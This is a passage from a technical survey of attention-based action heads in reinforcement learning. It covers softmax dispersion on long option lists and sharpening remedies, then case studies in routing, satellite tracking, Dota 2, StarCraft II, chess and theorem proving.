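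Without positional encoding or another input that reveals the count, attention layers also compute the same vectors when every option on the list is duplicated. Each attention weight halves, but each item counts twice, so the weighted averages stay the same. The balance among the options stays correct, but a separate "hold" score cannot adjust to the longer list unless the network also receives the number of options as an input.

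### Lists longer than those in training

A long list can weaken a good choice even without exact copies. Suppose every score must lie between −B and B. The best option has the highest possible probability when it scores B and all the other n − 1 options score −B:

π = exp(B) / (exp(B) + (n − 1) exp(−B)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−2B))

For B = 2, this ceiling is 0.86 with 10 options, 0.36 with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. With 1,000 options, the agent would therefore sample something other than the best option at least about 95% of the time.

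Cosine similarity makes this a practical concern, because it limits the scores to between −1 and 1. Without a temperature, the robot controller could give the best of its eight candidates a probability of at most 0.51. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.1 would raise B to 10 and the maximum probability to almost 1.

The same is true of routing heads that clip their scores at 10. With 1,000 options their ceiling is about 0.999998, and it would fall to one half only with roughly 485 million options. The probability these heads give the best option therefore depends on the gap that training creates between its score and the others. If the gap is g for every other option, the formula is the same with g in place of 2B. A head that gives the best of 20 options a probability of 0.9 needs a gap of only 5.14, and training may not increase it much further, because the gradient on the scores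 shrinks as the choice becomes nearly certain. The table shows how the probability changes on longer lists if this gap stays the same.

| Number of options | Ceiling for scores within ±2 | Ceiling for scores within ±10 | Probability with a gap of 5.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | over 0.99999 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.74 | over 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.36 | over 0.99999 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | over 0.99999 | 0.15 |

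The gap would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of other options to keep the probability at 0.9, reaching 6.8 for 100 options and 9.1 for 1,000. Both gaps are well within what clipping allows, but training with only 20 options does not require the head to produce them.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result, which they call dispersion. If δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible scores and T is the temperature, every softmax weight lies between exp(−δ/T)/n and exp(δ/T)/n. As n grows, all the weights, including the best item's, shrink in proportion to 1/n. They also showed that a standard Transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores, so on long enough inputs this happens in every attention layer that covers the whole input. The proof requires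 only that the inputs be bounded, so it should apply equally to cities in a square.

How soon it happens depends on δ. When Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a file of about 4,000 tokens, the difference between the highest and lowest scores in an attention head averaged 5.7. With that difference, the ceiling is about 0.75 for 100 items and 0.07 for 4,000.

They also trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. The training sets had at most 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

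That network used internal attention, so a smaller weight on the largest item meant that less of its content reached the next layer. An action head that takes the highest score avoids this problem, because it picks the best option as long as that option still ranks first, even with a probability of only 0.05. Dispersion directly affects the head only when it samples, which it does in exploration, in training on long lists and in methods that draw many tours and keep the best.

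Longer lists also cause ranking errors. *Distance-aware Attention Reshaping* (2024) gives two reasons why attention in routing models spreads out on larger maps. Larger maps have more cities near the good candidates, and these cities get similar scores, which is a less extreme version of the two-bus problem. They also have more unrelated cities with unpredictable scores, some of which happen to be high. If each other option independently has a 0.1% chance of outscoring the best one, the best option is outscored in about 2% of choices among 20 options and 63% of choices among 1,000. When this happens, lowering the temperature makes the agent more likely to choose a wrong option.

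In *From Comparison to Selection*, Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues (2026) measured the spread directly in a delivery-routing model with a pointer head and clipping at 10. On problems with 100 customers, a model trained on 20 customers had about twice the entropy, over the whole route, of a model trained on 100. Dispersion cannot be the only cause, because a model trained on 100 customers was also the most uncertain when tested on 20, where it had fewer options than in training. Lists longer or shorter than those in training seem to make the scores less distinct.

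### Sharper and sparser weights

If the required gap grows with log n, one remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows the same way. Lassoued and colleagues tested the factor log n / log n₀, where n₀ is the list length in training. In the example with a gap of 5.14, going from 20 options to 100 multiplies the gap by 1.54, and the best option gets a probability of 0.96, compared with 0.63 without the factor. The lemma no longer applies, because the scaled scores are not bounded as n grows.

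They applied the factor to the attention in the encoder and decoder of the finished model, without retraining it. For the model trained on 20 customers and tested on 100, this reduced its excess cost relative to a model trained on 100 from 5.23% to 3.83%. The agent always took the highest-scoring customer in these tests, so sharpening the final scores alone could not have changed any choice. The improvement must have come from the internal attention, which affected the ranking.

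Veličković and colleagues instead adjusted the temperature according to the entropy of the weights, lowering it when entropy was high. This raised the accuracy of their small network from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. They describe the method as ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

A more radical remedy replaces softmax with a function that can give weights of exactly zero. The simplest is sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold t from every score and sets negative results to zero:

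p(i) = max(0, z(i) − t)

The threshold is the value that makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, it is 0.25, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding another thousand options with a score of 0 would not change these weights. With softmax, adding them would lower the first option's weight from 0.51 to 0.003.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) studied entmax, a family of functions that runs from softmax to sparsemax. They trained small Transformers on inputs of 64 tokens to look up entries that matched a query, then tested them on much longer inputs. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

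| Attention weights | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Softmax with scores scaled by log n | 90.6 | 26.7 |
| Entmax | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 99.0 | 95.3 |

Plain entmax did worse than softmax at 16,384 tokens, so sparsity alone was not enough. The best version overall also learned how strongly to scale each attention head's scores, depending on the input and its length. But on a task that required copying inputs 64 times longer than those in training, entmax with learned scaling reached 86.6%, while softmax with scaling reached 95.8%.

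These results come from supervised training of internal attention and do not show a problem that an action head would have. An agent never samples an option whose probability is exactly zero, so it cannot discover that the option is good. The option's score also gets no gradient, because a small change in it leaves all the weights the same. A wrongly excluded option is therefore effectively masked, whereas softmax would let it recover slowly.

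## Choosing one item from a set: routes, satellites and game units

An attention action head suits problems in which each option is one object, such as a city, a satellite or a game unit. The program can list the objects and describe each with a vector, and a fixed rule turns the chosen object into an action. Several well-known systems work this way, and most have performed well. The head's contribution is harder to judge because developers usually changed the encoder, the training method and the output layer together. Isolating it requires comparing agents that differ only in how they score the options.

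### Routing results from 2018

Kool and colleagues trained separate copies of their routing model for maps of 20, 50 and 100 cities, using 128 million random maps for each. Training the 100-city copy took about 46 hours on two graphics processors. They then tested each copy on 10,000 new maps. The table shows how much longer, in percent, the average tour was than the shortest possible one.

| Method | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
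|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest unvisited city | 17.2 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| Farthest insertion | 2.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Bello and colleagues, most probable city each time | 1.4 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Kool and colleagues, most probable city each time | 0.34 | 1.76 | 4.53 |
| Kool and colleagues, best of 1,280 sampled tours | 0.08 | 0.52 | 2.26 |

Like the network, the nearest-city rule masks the visited cities and takes the highest-scoring one that remains, but it scores each city by the negative of its distance. The difference between 24.7% and 4.53% at 100 cities therefore measures the value of the whole learned score, including the encoder and the query. It does not show that matching a query with keys is the best way to compute that score.

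Farthest insertion repeatedly takes the city farthest from the current loop and inserts it where it adds the least length. On 100-city problems, this simple rule came within a percentage point of the 2016 pointer network, so a learned score was not always much better than a good hand-written rule.

The gap between the network's tours and the shortest possible ones grew with the number of cities. A longer tour involves more choices, and the agent cannot change an early one. Sampling many tours helps because a mistake in one need not occur in the next, but it is slow. For the 10,000 maps of 100 cities, sampling took an hour on one graphics processor, while producing a single tour per map took six seconds. Concorde, a specialised solver, found the optimal tours in three minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors.

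The network therefore had little practical use for the plain travelling salesman problem. Kool and colleagues wanted to develop one method that could learn several kinds of routing problem with the same settings, not to beat Concorde. Some of those problems lack such a fast solver.

The case for the network was stronger on delivery problems, where a vehicle with limited capacity has to return to a depot to reload. For 10,000 problems with 100 customers, the specialised heuristic LKH3 took 13 hours. The network took eight seconds to produce routes that were 7.3% longer than LKH3's, or two hours with sampling to reduce the gap to 3.7%. The programs ran on different hardware, so these times are only a rough guide.

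Choosing one city at a time also helps when information arrives during the trip. In one problem, the agent had to collect a minimum total prize and incurred a penalty for every city it skipped, but it learned a city's actual prize only on arrival. The network could take each new prize into account in its next query. The alternative was to plan a full tour with a search program, follow part of it and plan again.

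With 20 cities, the network's average cost was 3.26, compared with 3.31 for the best version of replanning. With 100 cities, replanning did better, at 6.16 against 6.32, but it took 16 hours to run on the test set, while the network took five seconds.

### Demands that change along the way

Nazari and colleagues (2018) had already adapted the pointer network to deliveries. In their problem, a customer's remaining demand changes when a vehicle delivers part of an order, and a recurrent encoder would then have to reread the whole list of customers.

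Kool and colleagues describe the model as having no recurrent encoder. A learned projection computes each customer's vector from that customer's own features, so the program can update a vector with little computation when the demand changes. This avoids the outdated keys discussed in the previous section. But a customer's key then contains no information about its neighbours, which matters because a customer is usually a better next stop if others are close by.

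On ordinary delivery problems with 100 customers, when each model always chose the most probable customer, Nazari and colleagues' routes were 10.1% longer than LKH3's, and Kool and colleagues' were 7.3% longer. When a customer's order could be split across several visits, the average lengths were closer, at 17.12 for Nazari and colleagues and 16.83 for Kool and colleagues. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of including information about neighbours in the keys, because the two models differ in their encoders, queries and training baselines.

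Kool and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on maps of 20 cities. They trained their own model and a recurrent pointer network with each of three baselines for the advantage. Their model did better than the pointer network with all three baselines, so its lead did not come only from the training method.

However, both models use attention scores as the policy's logits, so the test provides evidence for the new encoder and query but not for the head. The recurrent network may also have been at a disadvantage, since Kool and colleagues could not reproduce the result Bello and colleagues reported for it.

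Two earlier systems did not use a pointer head. One estimated an action value for each city and inserted the city with the best value into the tour. Its tours for 20 cities were about 1.4% longer than optimal. The other produced a whole tour at once, and its tours were about 2.5% longer than optimal. Both gaps were larger than the 0.34% reported by Kool and colleagues, but the two systems also used different networks and training methods.

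### Routing in 2025 and 2026

Later models with the same kind of head came much closer to specialised solvers. POMO's excess for 100 customers was 1.0% in the 2025 tests described in the previous section, while the 2018 model's was 3.7% even with sampling. The tests were separate, so the difference is only a rough measure of progress. The improvement did not require giving up fixed keys, which POMO also uses.

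Problems larger than those in training remain difficult. In the 2026 tests by Lassoued and colleagues, going from 20 customers to 100 raised costs noticeably, even with rescaled attention. Real delivery networks can have thousands of customers, and these tests do not show how well the heads would work at that size. Dispersion and ranking errors would probably both be worse.

### A satellite tracker with a short list

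VISTA, published in September 2026, keeps track of objects in orbit. It avoids long lists by choosing from a small part of a large catalogue. An object's estimated position grows less certain until a sensor observes the object again, and there are far more objects than sensors. Every five seconds, each sensor either gets a target or holds its aim. A simulated run of about five and a half hours contains roughly 4,000 decisions per sensor.

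Leiva-Vélez and colleagues first use a fixed rule to remove the objects that a sensor cannot observe. The rule ranks the rest by their uncertainty and the time since their last observation, and keeps the top K as candidates (K is 30 or 60 in most tests). Attention layers then share information among the vectors for the candidates, the sensor and its teammates. A recurrent layer adds the sensor's history and supplies the query, and the candidates' vectors supply the keys.

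With K set to 60, the head has at most 61 options, including "hold", whether the catalogue contains 2,000 objects or 20,000. A larger catalogue therefore does not spread the probabilities over more options, but the sensor cannot choose an object outside the top 60, however useful observing it would be.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues measured this loss by changing K without retraining the policy, which isolates the effect of the list's length. With 5,000 objects, raising K from 15 to 30 reduced the final uncertainty by 73%. The total reduction was 84% at K = 45 and 87% at K = 60, with little further gain beyond that. The results also show that the ranking rule alone would be a poor policy, because the best target is often not among its first few choices.

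### What VISTA's baselines can show

The main learned baseline was a recurrent network that takes the candidates as one long vector and has a fixed output for each slot in the list. Another baseline, expected information gain, picks the target whose observation should immediately reduce uncertainty the most. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Test | Fixed-slot network | Expected information gain | VISTA |
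|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sensor, 30 objects: seconds until average uncertainty falls to 1 km | 19,245 | 18,745 | 13,245 |
| 12 sensors, 2,000 objects: average uncertainty after five hours, km | 12.57 | 3.42 | 0.085 |
| 12 sensors, 5,000 objects, no retraining: average uncertainty after five hours, km | 27.74 | 29.87 | 0.82 |

In the first test, every object kept the same slot throughout a run, and the fixed-slot network was almost as fast as the information-gain rule. In the second test, objects moved in and out of the list, so an output could refer to a different satellite from one decision to the next. The fixed-slot network ended with nearly four times the uncertainty of the information-gain rule. This is consistent with changing slots being the problem, which a pointer head avoids because each score stays attached to its object.

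But the second test also had more sensors, different orbits, faster pointing and a simpler measurement model. The two networks also differed in more than their output layers. In the first test, VISTA had 52,770 parameters and trained for 25 million steps, while the fixed-slot network had about 2.7 million parameters and trained for 700 million steps. Each network's settings were tuned separately.

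The results therefore support VISTA as a whole, and Leiva-Vélez and colleagues leave tests of its separate parts to future work. One useful test would put a fixed output layer on top of VISTA's attention encoder. In such a test of the previous section's robot controller, the query-and-key selector succeeded more often than a fixed output layer with the same candidates.

VISTA also kept working in much larger simulations without retraining. With 48 sensors, it reduced the average uncertainty for 20,000 objects to 1 km within five hours in at least 80% of runs, but with 42 sensors it did not. Across the catalogue sizes tested, it needed roughly one sensor for every 412 objects. These figures come from only two to six runs per configuration, in a simulation with idealised orbits and measurements, so they are not estimates for a real sensor network.

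The single-sensor policy handled a longer catalogue better than an unfamiliar kind of orbit. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained it on orbits tilted between 35 and 85 degrees from the equator. When they tested it on a range centred on 150 degrees, its final uncertainty was 69% higher than that of the information-gain rule and slightly higher than that of the fixed-slot network. A pointer head can accept any satellite with the right features, but its scores may be poor for satellites unlike those in training.

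Each sensor makes its own choice, so the softmax does not stop two sensors from picking the same object. In a test with four sensors, however, 98.3% of pairs of active sensors had different targets. The policy's inputs included information about teammates, and its reward penalised duplicate targets.

That test used two types of sensor, one better at short range and the other at long range. Swapping the type labels in the input, without changing the sensors, raised the final uncertainty by 76%, so the labels clearly affected the choices. This is stronger evidence than the exploratory correlations that Leiva-Vélez and colleagues report between VISTA's internal attention and features such as uncertainty.

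### OpenAI Five and its 189 units

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map, and each player controls one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled a whole team with five copies of one network.

For each hero action, the network chooses a main action (such as moving, attacking or casting a spell), one of 4 short delays, one of 189 units and one of 81 positions on a small grid. With up to 30 main actions, there are up to 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Choosing each part separately requires at most 30 + 4 + 189 + 81 = 304 scores.

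The encoder turns the features of each unit, such as its position and health, into a vector. The network condenses these vectors into a summary of the game, which goes into a recurrent layer with 4,096 units of memory. It also passes the separate vectors around the recurrent layer to the action head, which scores each unit by matching the recurrent state against that unit's vector. The recurrent state is the query, and the unit vectors are the keys.

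The input always has 189 places for units, so a fixed layer with 189 outputs would also have been possible. But many of these places hold minor units that come and go, and if there are too many units of one kind, the program keeps those closest to the team's heroes. The same place can therefore hold a different unit a moment later, as in VISTA's list of candidates.

OpenAI Five used hand-written filters to remove unavailable main actions, but it did not mask every invalid target. The agent could still choose a unit that the action could not affect, in which case the game did nothing.

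Training left out choices that the main action had made irrelevant. If a hero moves to a point on the map, for example, its choice of unit has no effect on the game, so a gradient computed for that choice from the game's rewards would be pure noise.

### Why teleporting had its own head

Berner and colleagues first used one head to choose targets for every action. It learned to pick good targets for spells and abilities in fights, but players use teleporting to move a hero across the map, and they use it much less often. Berner and colleagues concluded that the other actions would drown out the learning signal from teleporting in a shared head, so they gave teleporting a separate one. The main action determines which head the agent uses.

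A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a head chooses between a nearby enemy and a distant friendly building but receives no information about which action the target is for. The enemy is the right target for an attack, and the building is the right target for a teleport. The head starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, and the right target is always worth 1 more than the wrong one. With two options, the average push on the better one's score is the difference in value times both probabilities, or 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

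If 99 of every 100 uses are attacks, the average push on the enemy's score is

0.99 × 0.25 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.245

Training therefore makes the head more likely to choose the enemy, even though this is always wrong for teleports. As the choice becomes more certain, the pushes from attacks and teleports shrink by the same factor, so attacks still outweigh teleports by 99 to 1. The head ends up choosing the enemy nearly every time.

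A separate teleport head receives none of the opposing updates. It may learn slowly, since only one use in a hundred is a teleport, but it learns in the right direction. Giving a shared head information about the main action could also solve the problem, provided the head can learn to use that information from so few examples of teleporting.

Rare actions also caused trouble elsewhere in the project. Hand-written rules controlled some parts of the game at first, and Berner and colleagues gradually handed control of more of these parts to the agent. Sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use a new action, so it never discovered the few situations in which that action would have helped. This fits the earlier result that softmax training recovers slowly once an option has become very unlikely.

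In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although this count includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. The games used only 17 of the 117 heroes, and fixed rules handled tasks such as buying items.

These results show that an extremely strong agent can include a unit-matching head, but not how much that head or the separate teleport head contributed. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, including some large ones, without full ablations, because each experiment was so expensive.

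### Separate choices of units and targets in AlphaStar

Commanding groups of units is a basic part of StarCraft II. OpenAI Five never had to do this in Dota 2, because Berner and colleagues removed the items that let a player control several units at once.

Oriol Vinyals, the first author on "Pointer Networks", also led the work on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) divides each action into what to do, which of the agent's units should do it, where to aim it and when to act next. These choices allow about 10²⁶ different actions at each step.

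The agent needs separate mechanisms for choosing its own units and choosing a target unit, because a single score for each unit could not represent both choices. For example, the agent may order ten of its soldiers to attack one enemy.

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, which uses an improved version of the network, the agent first chooses the type of action and its timing. A pointer network then selects the agent's own units in 64 sequential draws, and another pointer step picks one target unit if the action needs one. The network turns each choice into a vector that affects the next choice, so the target can depend on which units will attack it.

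The two steps also need different masks. In *TStarBot-X*, an agent modelled closely on AlphaStar, each of 117 abilities has one mask for the units that can carry it out and another for the units it can target. *TacticCraft* (2025) keeps the same division, and both of its unit heads compare a vector for the chosen action with vectors for the units.

Combining these choices in one step gives the agent an advantage over people, who must select their units before giving an order. When an earlier version of *TStarBot-X* also had to select units first, only about half its actions were effective, compared with 80 to 85% when selection was part of the order. Comparisons with human players therefore reflect how the actions are designed as well as how well the agent chooses.

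### The AlphaStar ablation

AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues also published an ablation in which they added components one after another and measured how often the resulting agent beat the game's built-in elite bot. Because the pointer network was one of those components, the ablation is the most direct evidence about it from any of these systems.

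| Version of the agent | Win rate against the elite bot |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| With action delays added | 7% |
| With the pointer network also added | 36% |
| With the Transformer also added | 71% |
| With scatter connections also added | 87% |

Scatter connections place each unit's vector at the unit's position on a map of the game, which lets the network combine information about units with information about terrain.

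Adding the pointer network raised the win rate by 29 percentage points, so the way an agent selects units can matter a lot. But this number is not a general measure of the head's value, because the pointer network was added before the Transformer and might have helped more or less with better unit vectors. The result also does not separate the effect of selecting the agent's own units from the effect of selecting a target.

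The agents in the ablation learned only by imitating human games, so the test shows that a pointer network made imitation more successful, but not that it made learning from reward easier. Vinyals and colleagues chose and tuned AlphaStar's components by their performance in supervised learning, so the final design depends on the assumption that what works for imitation also works for learning from reward.

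*AlphaStar Unplugged* does not test that assumption for unit selection, because its actor-critic agents chose units by imitation. The agents learned from recorded games and used reward to improve only the type and timing of their actions.

### Changing the encoder or the scoring rule

*Perceiver IO* (2021) replaced the Transformer that encodes units in AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent, and kept the pointer network that selects among them. This experiment tests how well an encoder supplies keys to the pointer network. Testing the pointer network itself would require keeping the encoder and changing how units are scored.

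In an early version of *TStarBot-X*, the encoder seemed to strongly affect which units the agent selected. This version used convolutions over the map instead of attention layers between units, to save computation. The trained agent tended to command groups of units that stood close together and rarely gave orders to just one or a few. This was an observation from development, not a controlled comparison, but it illustrates that the head can use only the distinctions that the unit vectors contain.

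Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *SCC*, changed the scoring rule itself. Their StarCraft II agent uses the additive score from the first pointer networks, but replaces the fixed vector v with a learned vector that depends on the chosen action a:

uᵢ = v(a)ᵀ tanh(W[q; hᵢ])

Here q is the query, hᵢ is the vector for unit i, [q; hᵢ] is their concatenation, and W is a learned matrix. The change was made because different actions need different targets. A repair order should usually go to a damaged friendly unit, and an attack order to a nearby enemy.

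Suppose the tanh gives (0.9, 0.1) for a damaged friendly tank and (0.2, 0.8) for a nearby enemy. If v is (1, 0) for repairing, the tank scores 0.9 and the enemy 0.2, but if v is (0, 1) for attacking, they score 0.1 and 0.8. The same game-unit vectors and W then produce opposite rankings. OpenAI Five's separate teleport head served a similar purpose, but SCC can adjust its scoring for every action without adding a full head for each.

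Wang and colleagues use this rule both to select the agent's own units and to choose a target. After imitation learning, SCC beat the elite bot in 97% of games, and after reinforcement learning it beat each of two top professional players 2–0. These wins show that the new scoring rule can work in a very strong agent. We can't tell how much the rule contributed, because SCC also differed from AlphaStar in its unit encoder, its way of condensing the unit vectors and its training procedure.

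## Choosing pairs and places: chess moves, proof steps and screen clicks

An attention action head can also score options that the network has to build from parts. For example, a chess move pairs a piece's starting square with its destination, a proof step pairs a rule with a formula, and a mouse click lands somewhere in a region of the screen.

### A table of chess moves

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes an attention head for Leela's networks that scores every move as a pair of squares.

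The encoder produces one vector for each of the 64 squares. The head turns each of these vectors into a query, which represents the square as the start of a move, and a key, which represents it as a destination. The score for moving from square i to square j is

z(i, j) = q(i)ᵀk(j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. The 64 queries and 64 keys give a 64 × 64 table of 4,096 scores.

Ordinary attention would apply softmax to each row of this table separately. The chess head applies one softmax to the whole table, so all the moves compete with one another. Suppose a knight and a rook can each go to square X or square Y:

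| | Score for X | Score for Y | Probability of X | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2 | 0 | 0.610 | 0.083 |
| Rook | 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.225 |

The agent moves the knight with probability 0.693, the sum of the first row. When it moves the knight, it chooses X as the destination 88% of the time. Applying softmax to each row separately would give only these conditional probabilities, which rank the destinations for each piece but don't determine which piece to move. AlphaStar chooses a unit and then a target, but here the agent chooses the piece and destination together from a single table.

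The pair structure can restrict the scores if the queries and keys have too few entries. If they had only one entry each, every piece would rank the destinations in the same order or in the reverse order. With 64 or more entries, the table can hold any combination of 4,096 scores. Monroe and Chalmers use 1,024 entries in their largest network. They also tried adding information about the squares' positions to the head and saw no benefit. They suggest this is probably because the vectors have far more entries than there are squares.

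### Promotions and illegal moves

The start and destination squares identify almost every chess move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same head, represents castling as a king move of two squares and an en passant capture as an ordinary diagonal move. Promotion is the exception, because a pawn that reaches the last rank can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and all four choices have the same start and destination.

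For promotions, the head computes four extra numbers from the key of the destination square, one for each piece. It adds each number to the score of the pawn's move:

z(i, j, piece) = z(i, j) + b(piece, j)

If the move scores 1 and the extra numbers are 2 for a queen and 0 for a knight, the two promotions score 3 and 1. Because b does not depend on the starting square, the head would give the same odds of queen to knight for any two pawns that could capture on the same last-rank square.

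Most entries in the table never correspond to a legal move. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) keeps only the 1,792 pairs of squares that a sliding piece or a knight could connect on an empty board. These pairs also cover king and pawn moves. Another 88 entries represent promotions, four for each of 22 possible pawn moves, making 1,880 in total. Usually only a few dozen of these moves are legal in a given position. The program identifies them using the rules of chess and masks the rest before the softmax. Monroe and Chalmers say they mask illegal moves to make training more stable.

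### The same network with two heads

Braun compared an attention head with an ordinary output layer, using the same convolutional network as the encoder in both cases and changing only the part that scores the moves. The ordinary (dense) head compresses the board into one long vector and has a separate row of parameters for each of the 1,880 moves. The from-to attention head matches starting squares with destinations, as in Leela.

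| | Dense head | From-to head |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the head | 483,680 | 50,048 |
| Error on held-out positions | baseline | 0.0298 nats lower |
| Speed, 512 positions at a time | baseline | about 1.9% lower |
| Speed, 64 positions at a time | baseline | about 9% lower |

The error is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the target moves. A reduction of 0.0298 nats means that the geometric mean of this probability rose by about 3%. The gain is small, but it came with roughly a tenth of the parameters in the head. Braun also used the saved parameters to widen the encoder, which reduced the error by only another 0.0018 nats.

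The 95% interval for the main result is narrow, from 0.0285 to 0.0311, but it accounts only for the choice of test positions, so another training run from different random starting parameters might give a different gap. The test measured how well the heads fitted stored data, and Braun does not report how many more games the from-to head would win.

Chess does not require a pointer head, because the 1,880 possible moves are the same in every game. The from-to head's advantage must come from sharing parameters among moves. When the network learns about landing on a given square, it updates its scores for every move that ends there, whereas the dense head learns a separate row of weights for each move.

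Spatial structure alone did not give this advantage. Braun also tested a head that gives each square a score for every type of move, such as "three squares diagonally forward". In a short test, this head's error was 2.183 nats, compared with 2.082 for the dense head, though it was still improving faster than the dense head when the test ended. Braun dropped it from self-play after it learned more slowly and played worse.

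### Learning from search

Braun's network started from random parameters and learned only from games against itself, so the project as a whole is reinforcement learning. Like AlphaZero, the program searches ahead before each move. The head that scores moves is trained to predict the result of that search, instead of being trained with a policy gradient.

The search repeatedly follows promising lines of play from the current position. At each position along a line, it takes the move a with the highest value of

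Q(s, a) + 1.5 · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P is the head's probability for the move, Q is the average result of the lines that began with it, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the number of visits to the position. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with P = 0.6, 60 visits and Q = 0.1 gets a total of about 0.25. A move with P = 0.05, 2 visits and Q = 0.3 gets 0.55, so the search tries it next. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes the training target.

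With cross-entropy, the push on each score is the target share minus the current probability. If the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the search gave the moves 20%, 70% and 10% of its visits, the pushes are −0.465, +0.455 and +0.010. One update adjusts all three scores towards the search's targets, whereas REINFORCE samples one move and scales its update by a noisy estimate of the advantage.

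This helps most with good moves to which the head gives a very low probability, which a policy gradient raises only slowly. If a move has a probability of 0.001 but gets 30% of the search's visits, the push on its score is 0.299. However, the search has to try the move first, and the formula gives few visits to moves with a low P. Braun therefore adds noise to the probabilities at the start of each search and forces some visits to neglected moves.

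Search also changes the role of the head when the program plays. Without search, the program plays the move with the highest score, and the attention weights are its policy. When it searches, the weights only influence which lines it explores, and it can still choose a move with a low weight. Against versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, Braun's final network had an Elo rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

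### Chessformer's gain of 100 Elo

Chessformer, the architecture that Monroe and colleagues published in May 2026, combines the from-to head with a Transformer encoder that treats each square as one item. It also represents the relations between squares in a new way. The network computes adjustments from the whole position and adds them to the internal attention scores, so that a rook's square, for instance, can draw on information from the squares a rook's move away.

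Monroe and colleagues tested a version of Leela with a 191-million-parameter Chessformer against one with a 195-million-parameter convolutional network. The Chessformer version was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 Elo at three time limits, with 2,000 games at each. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

This gain can't be attributed to the head alone, because the two networks have different encoders and Monroe and colleagues did not test Chessformer with another head. Their games without search suggest that most of the improvement came from something other than the head. In these games, each network chose moves either by taking the one with the highest policy score or by predicting the outcome after every legal move and taking the one with the best prediction.

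| How the agent chose | Convolutional network | Chessformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest policy score | 2,096 | 2,374 | 278 |
| Best predicted outcome | 2,168 | 2,466 | 298 |

The second method doesn't use the move scores, but it gained at least as much as the first. The from-to head could have helped it only indirectly, by shaping the encoder during training. In a separate test with networks of about 4 million parameters, the new treatment of squares by itself added 83 Elo over the simplest alternative.

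Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer on a fixed collection of games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, so Chessformer did not learn from its own games either. The training targets were the search results. This is distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the output of another system, here a network combined with search. The result shows that the head can represent very strong play, but it doesn't show that the head learns well from reward.

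The network that generated those games is more relevant to reinforcement learning because it already had the same kind of head and came from a self-play run. Together with Braun's run, it shows that a from-to head can work in a full self-play loop. The same architecture, trained on human games without any reward, predicted the player's move 57.1% of the time.

Each attention head in Chessformer's internal layers also computes a 64 × 64 table, but these tables move information between squares and do not select moves. A later section describes causal tests of these tables in Leela.

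### Choosing the next step of a proof

Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2019) trained an attention head from reward in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to First-Order Logic Theorem Proving*. Their system, TRAIL, guides an automated theorem prover. The prover assumes that the statement to be proved is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It works with clauses, which are simple statements joined by "or".

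At every step the prover has a set of processed clauses, which it has already used, and a list of available inferences. Each inference pairs a rule with a clause that the prover has not yet processed. Carrying one out can produce new clauses, which add new inferences to the list. Because the list keeps changing, a fixed output layer would not suit it.

TRAIL turns every inference and every processed clause into a vector. The clause vectors also include information about the statement to be proved. If the columns of A hold the inference vectors and the columns of C hold the clause vectors, the table of scores is

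H = AᵀWC

where W is a learned matrix. Each row of H belongs to one inference and each column to one processed clause. In the chess head every cell of the table is a possible move, but in TRAIL only the rows are options. The network takes the highest score in each row and applies softmax to the results. For three inferences and two clauses, this could give:

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Highest score | Probability |
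|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference A | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Inference B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Inference C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

If the prover then processes a third clause that scores 3 with inference C and very little with the others, the probability of C rises to 0.665. One well-matched clause is enough to make an inference the most probable. Because the network takes the highest score and the existing vectors do not change when a new clause arrives, an inference's score can rise during a proof attempt but never fall. This is a drawback when a later clause makes an inference pointless, since the network can lower its probability only by scoring other inferences higher.

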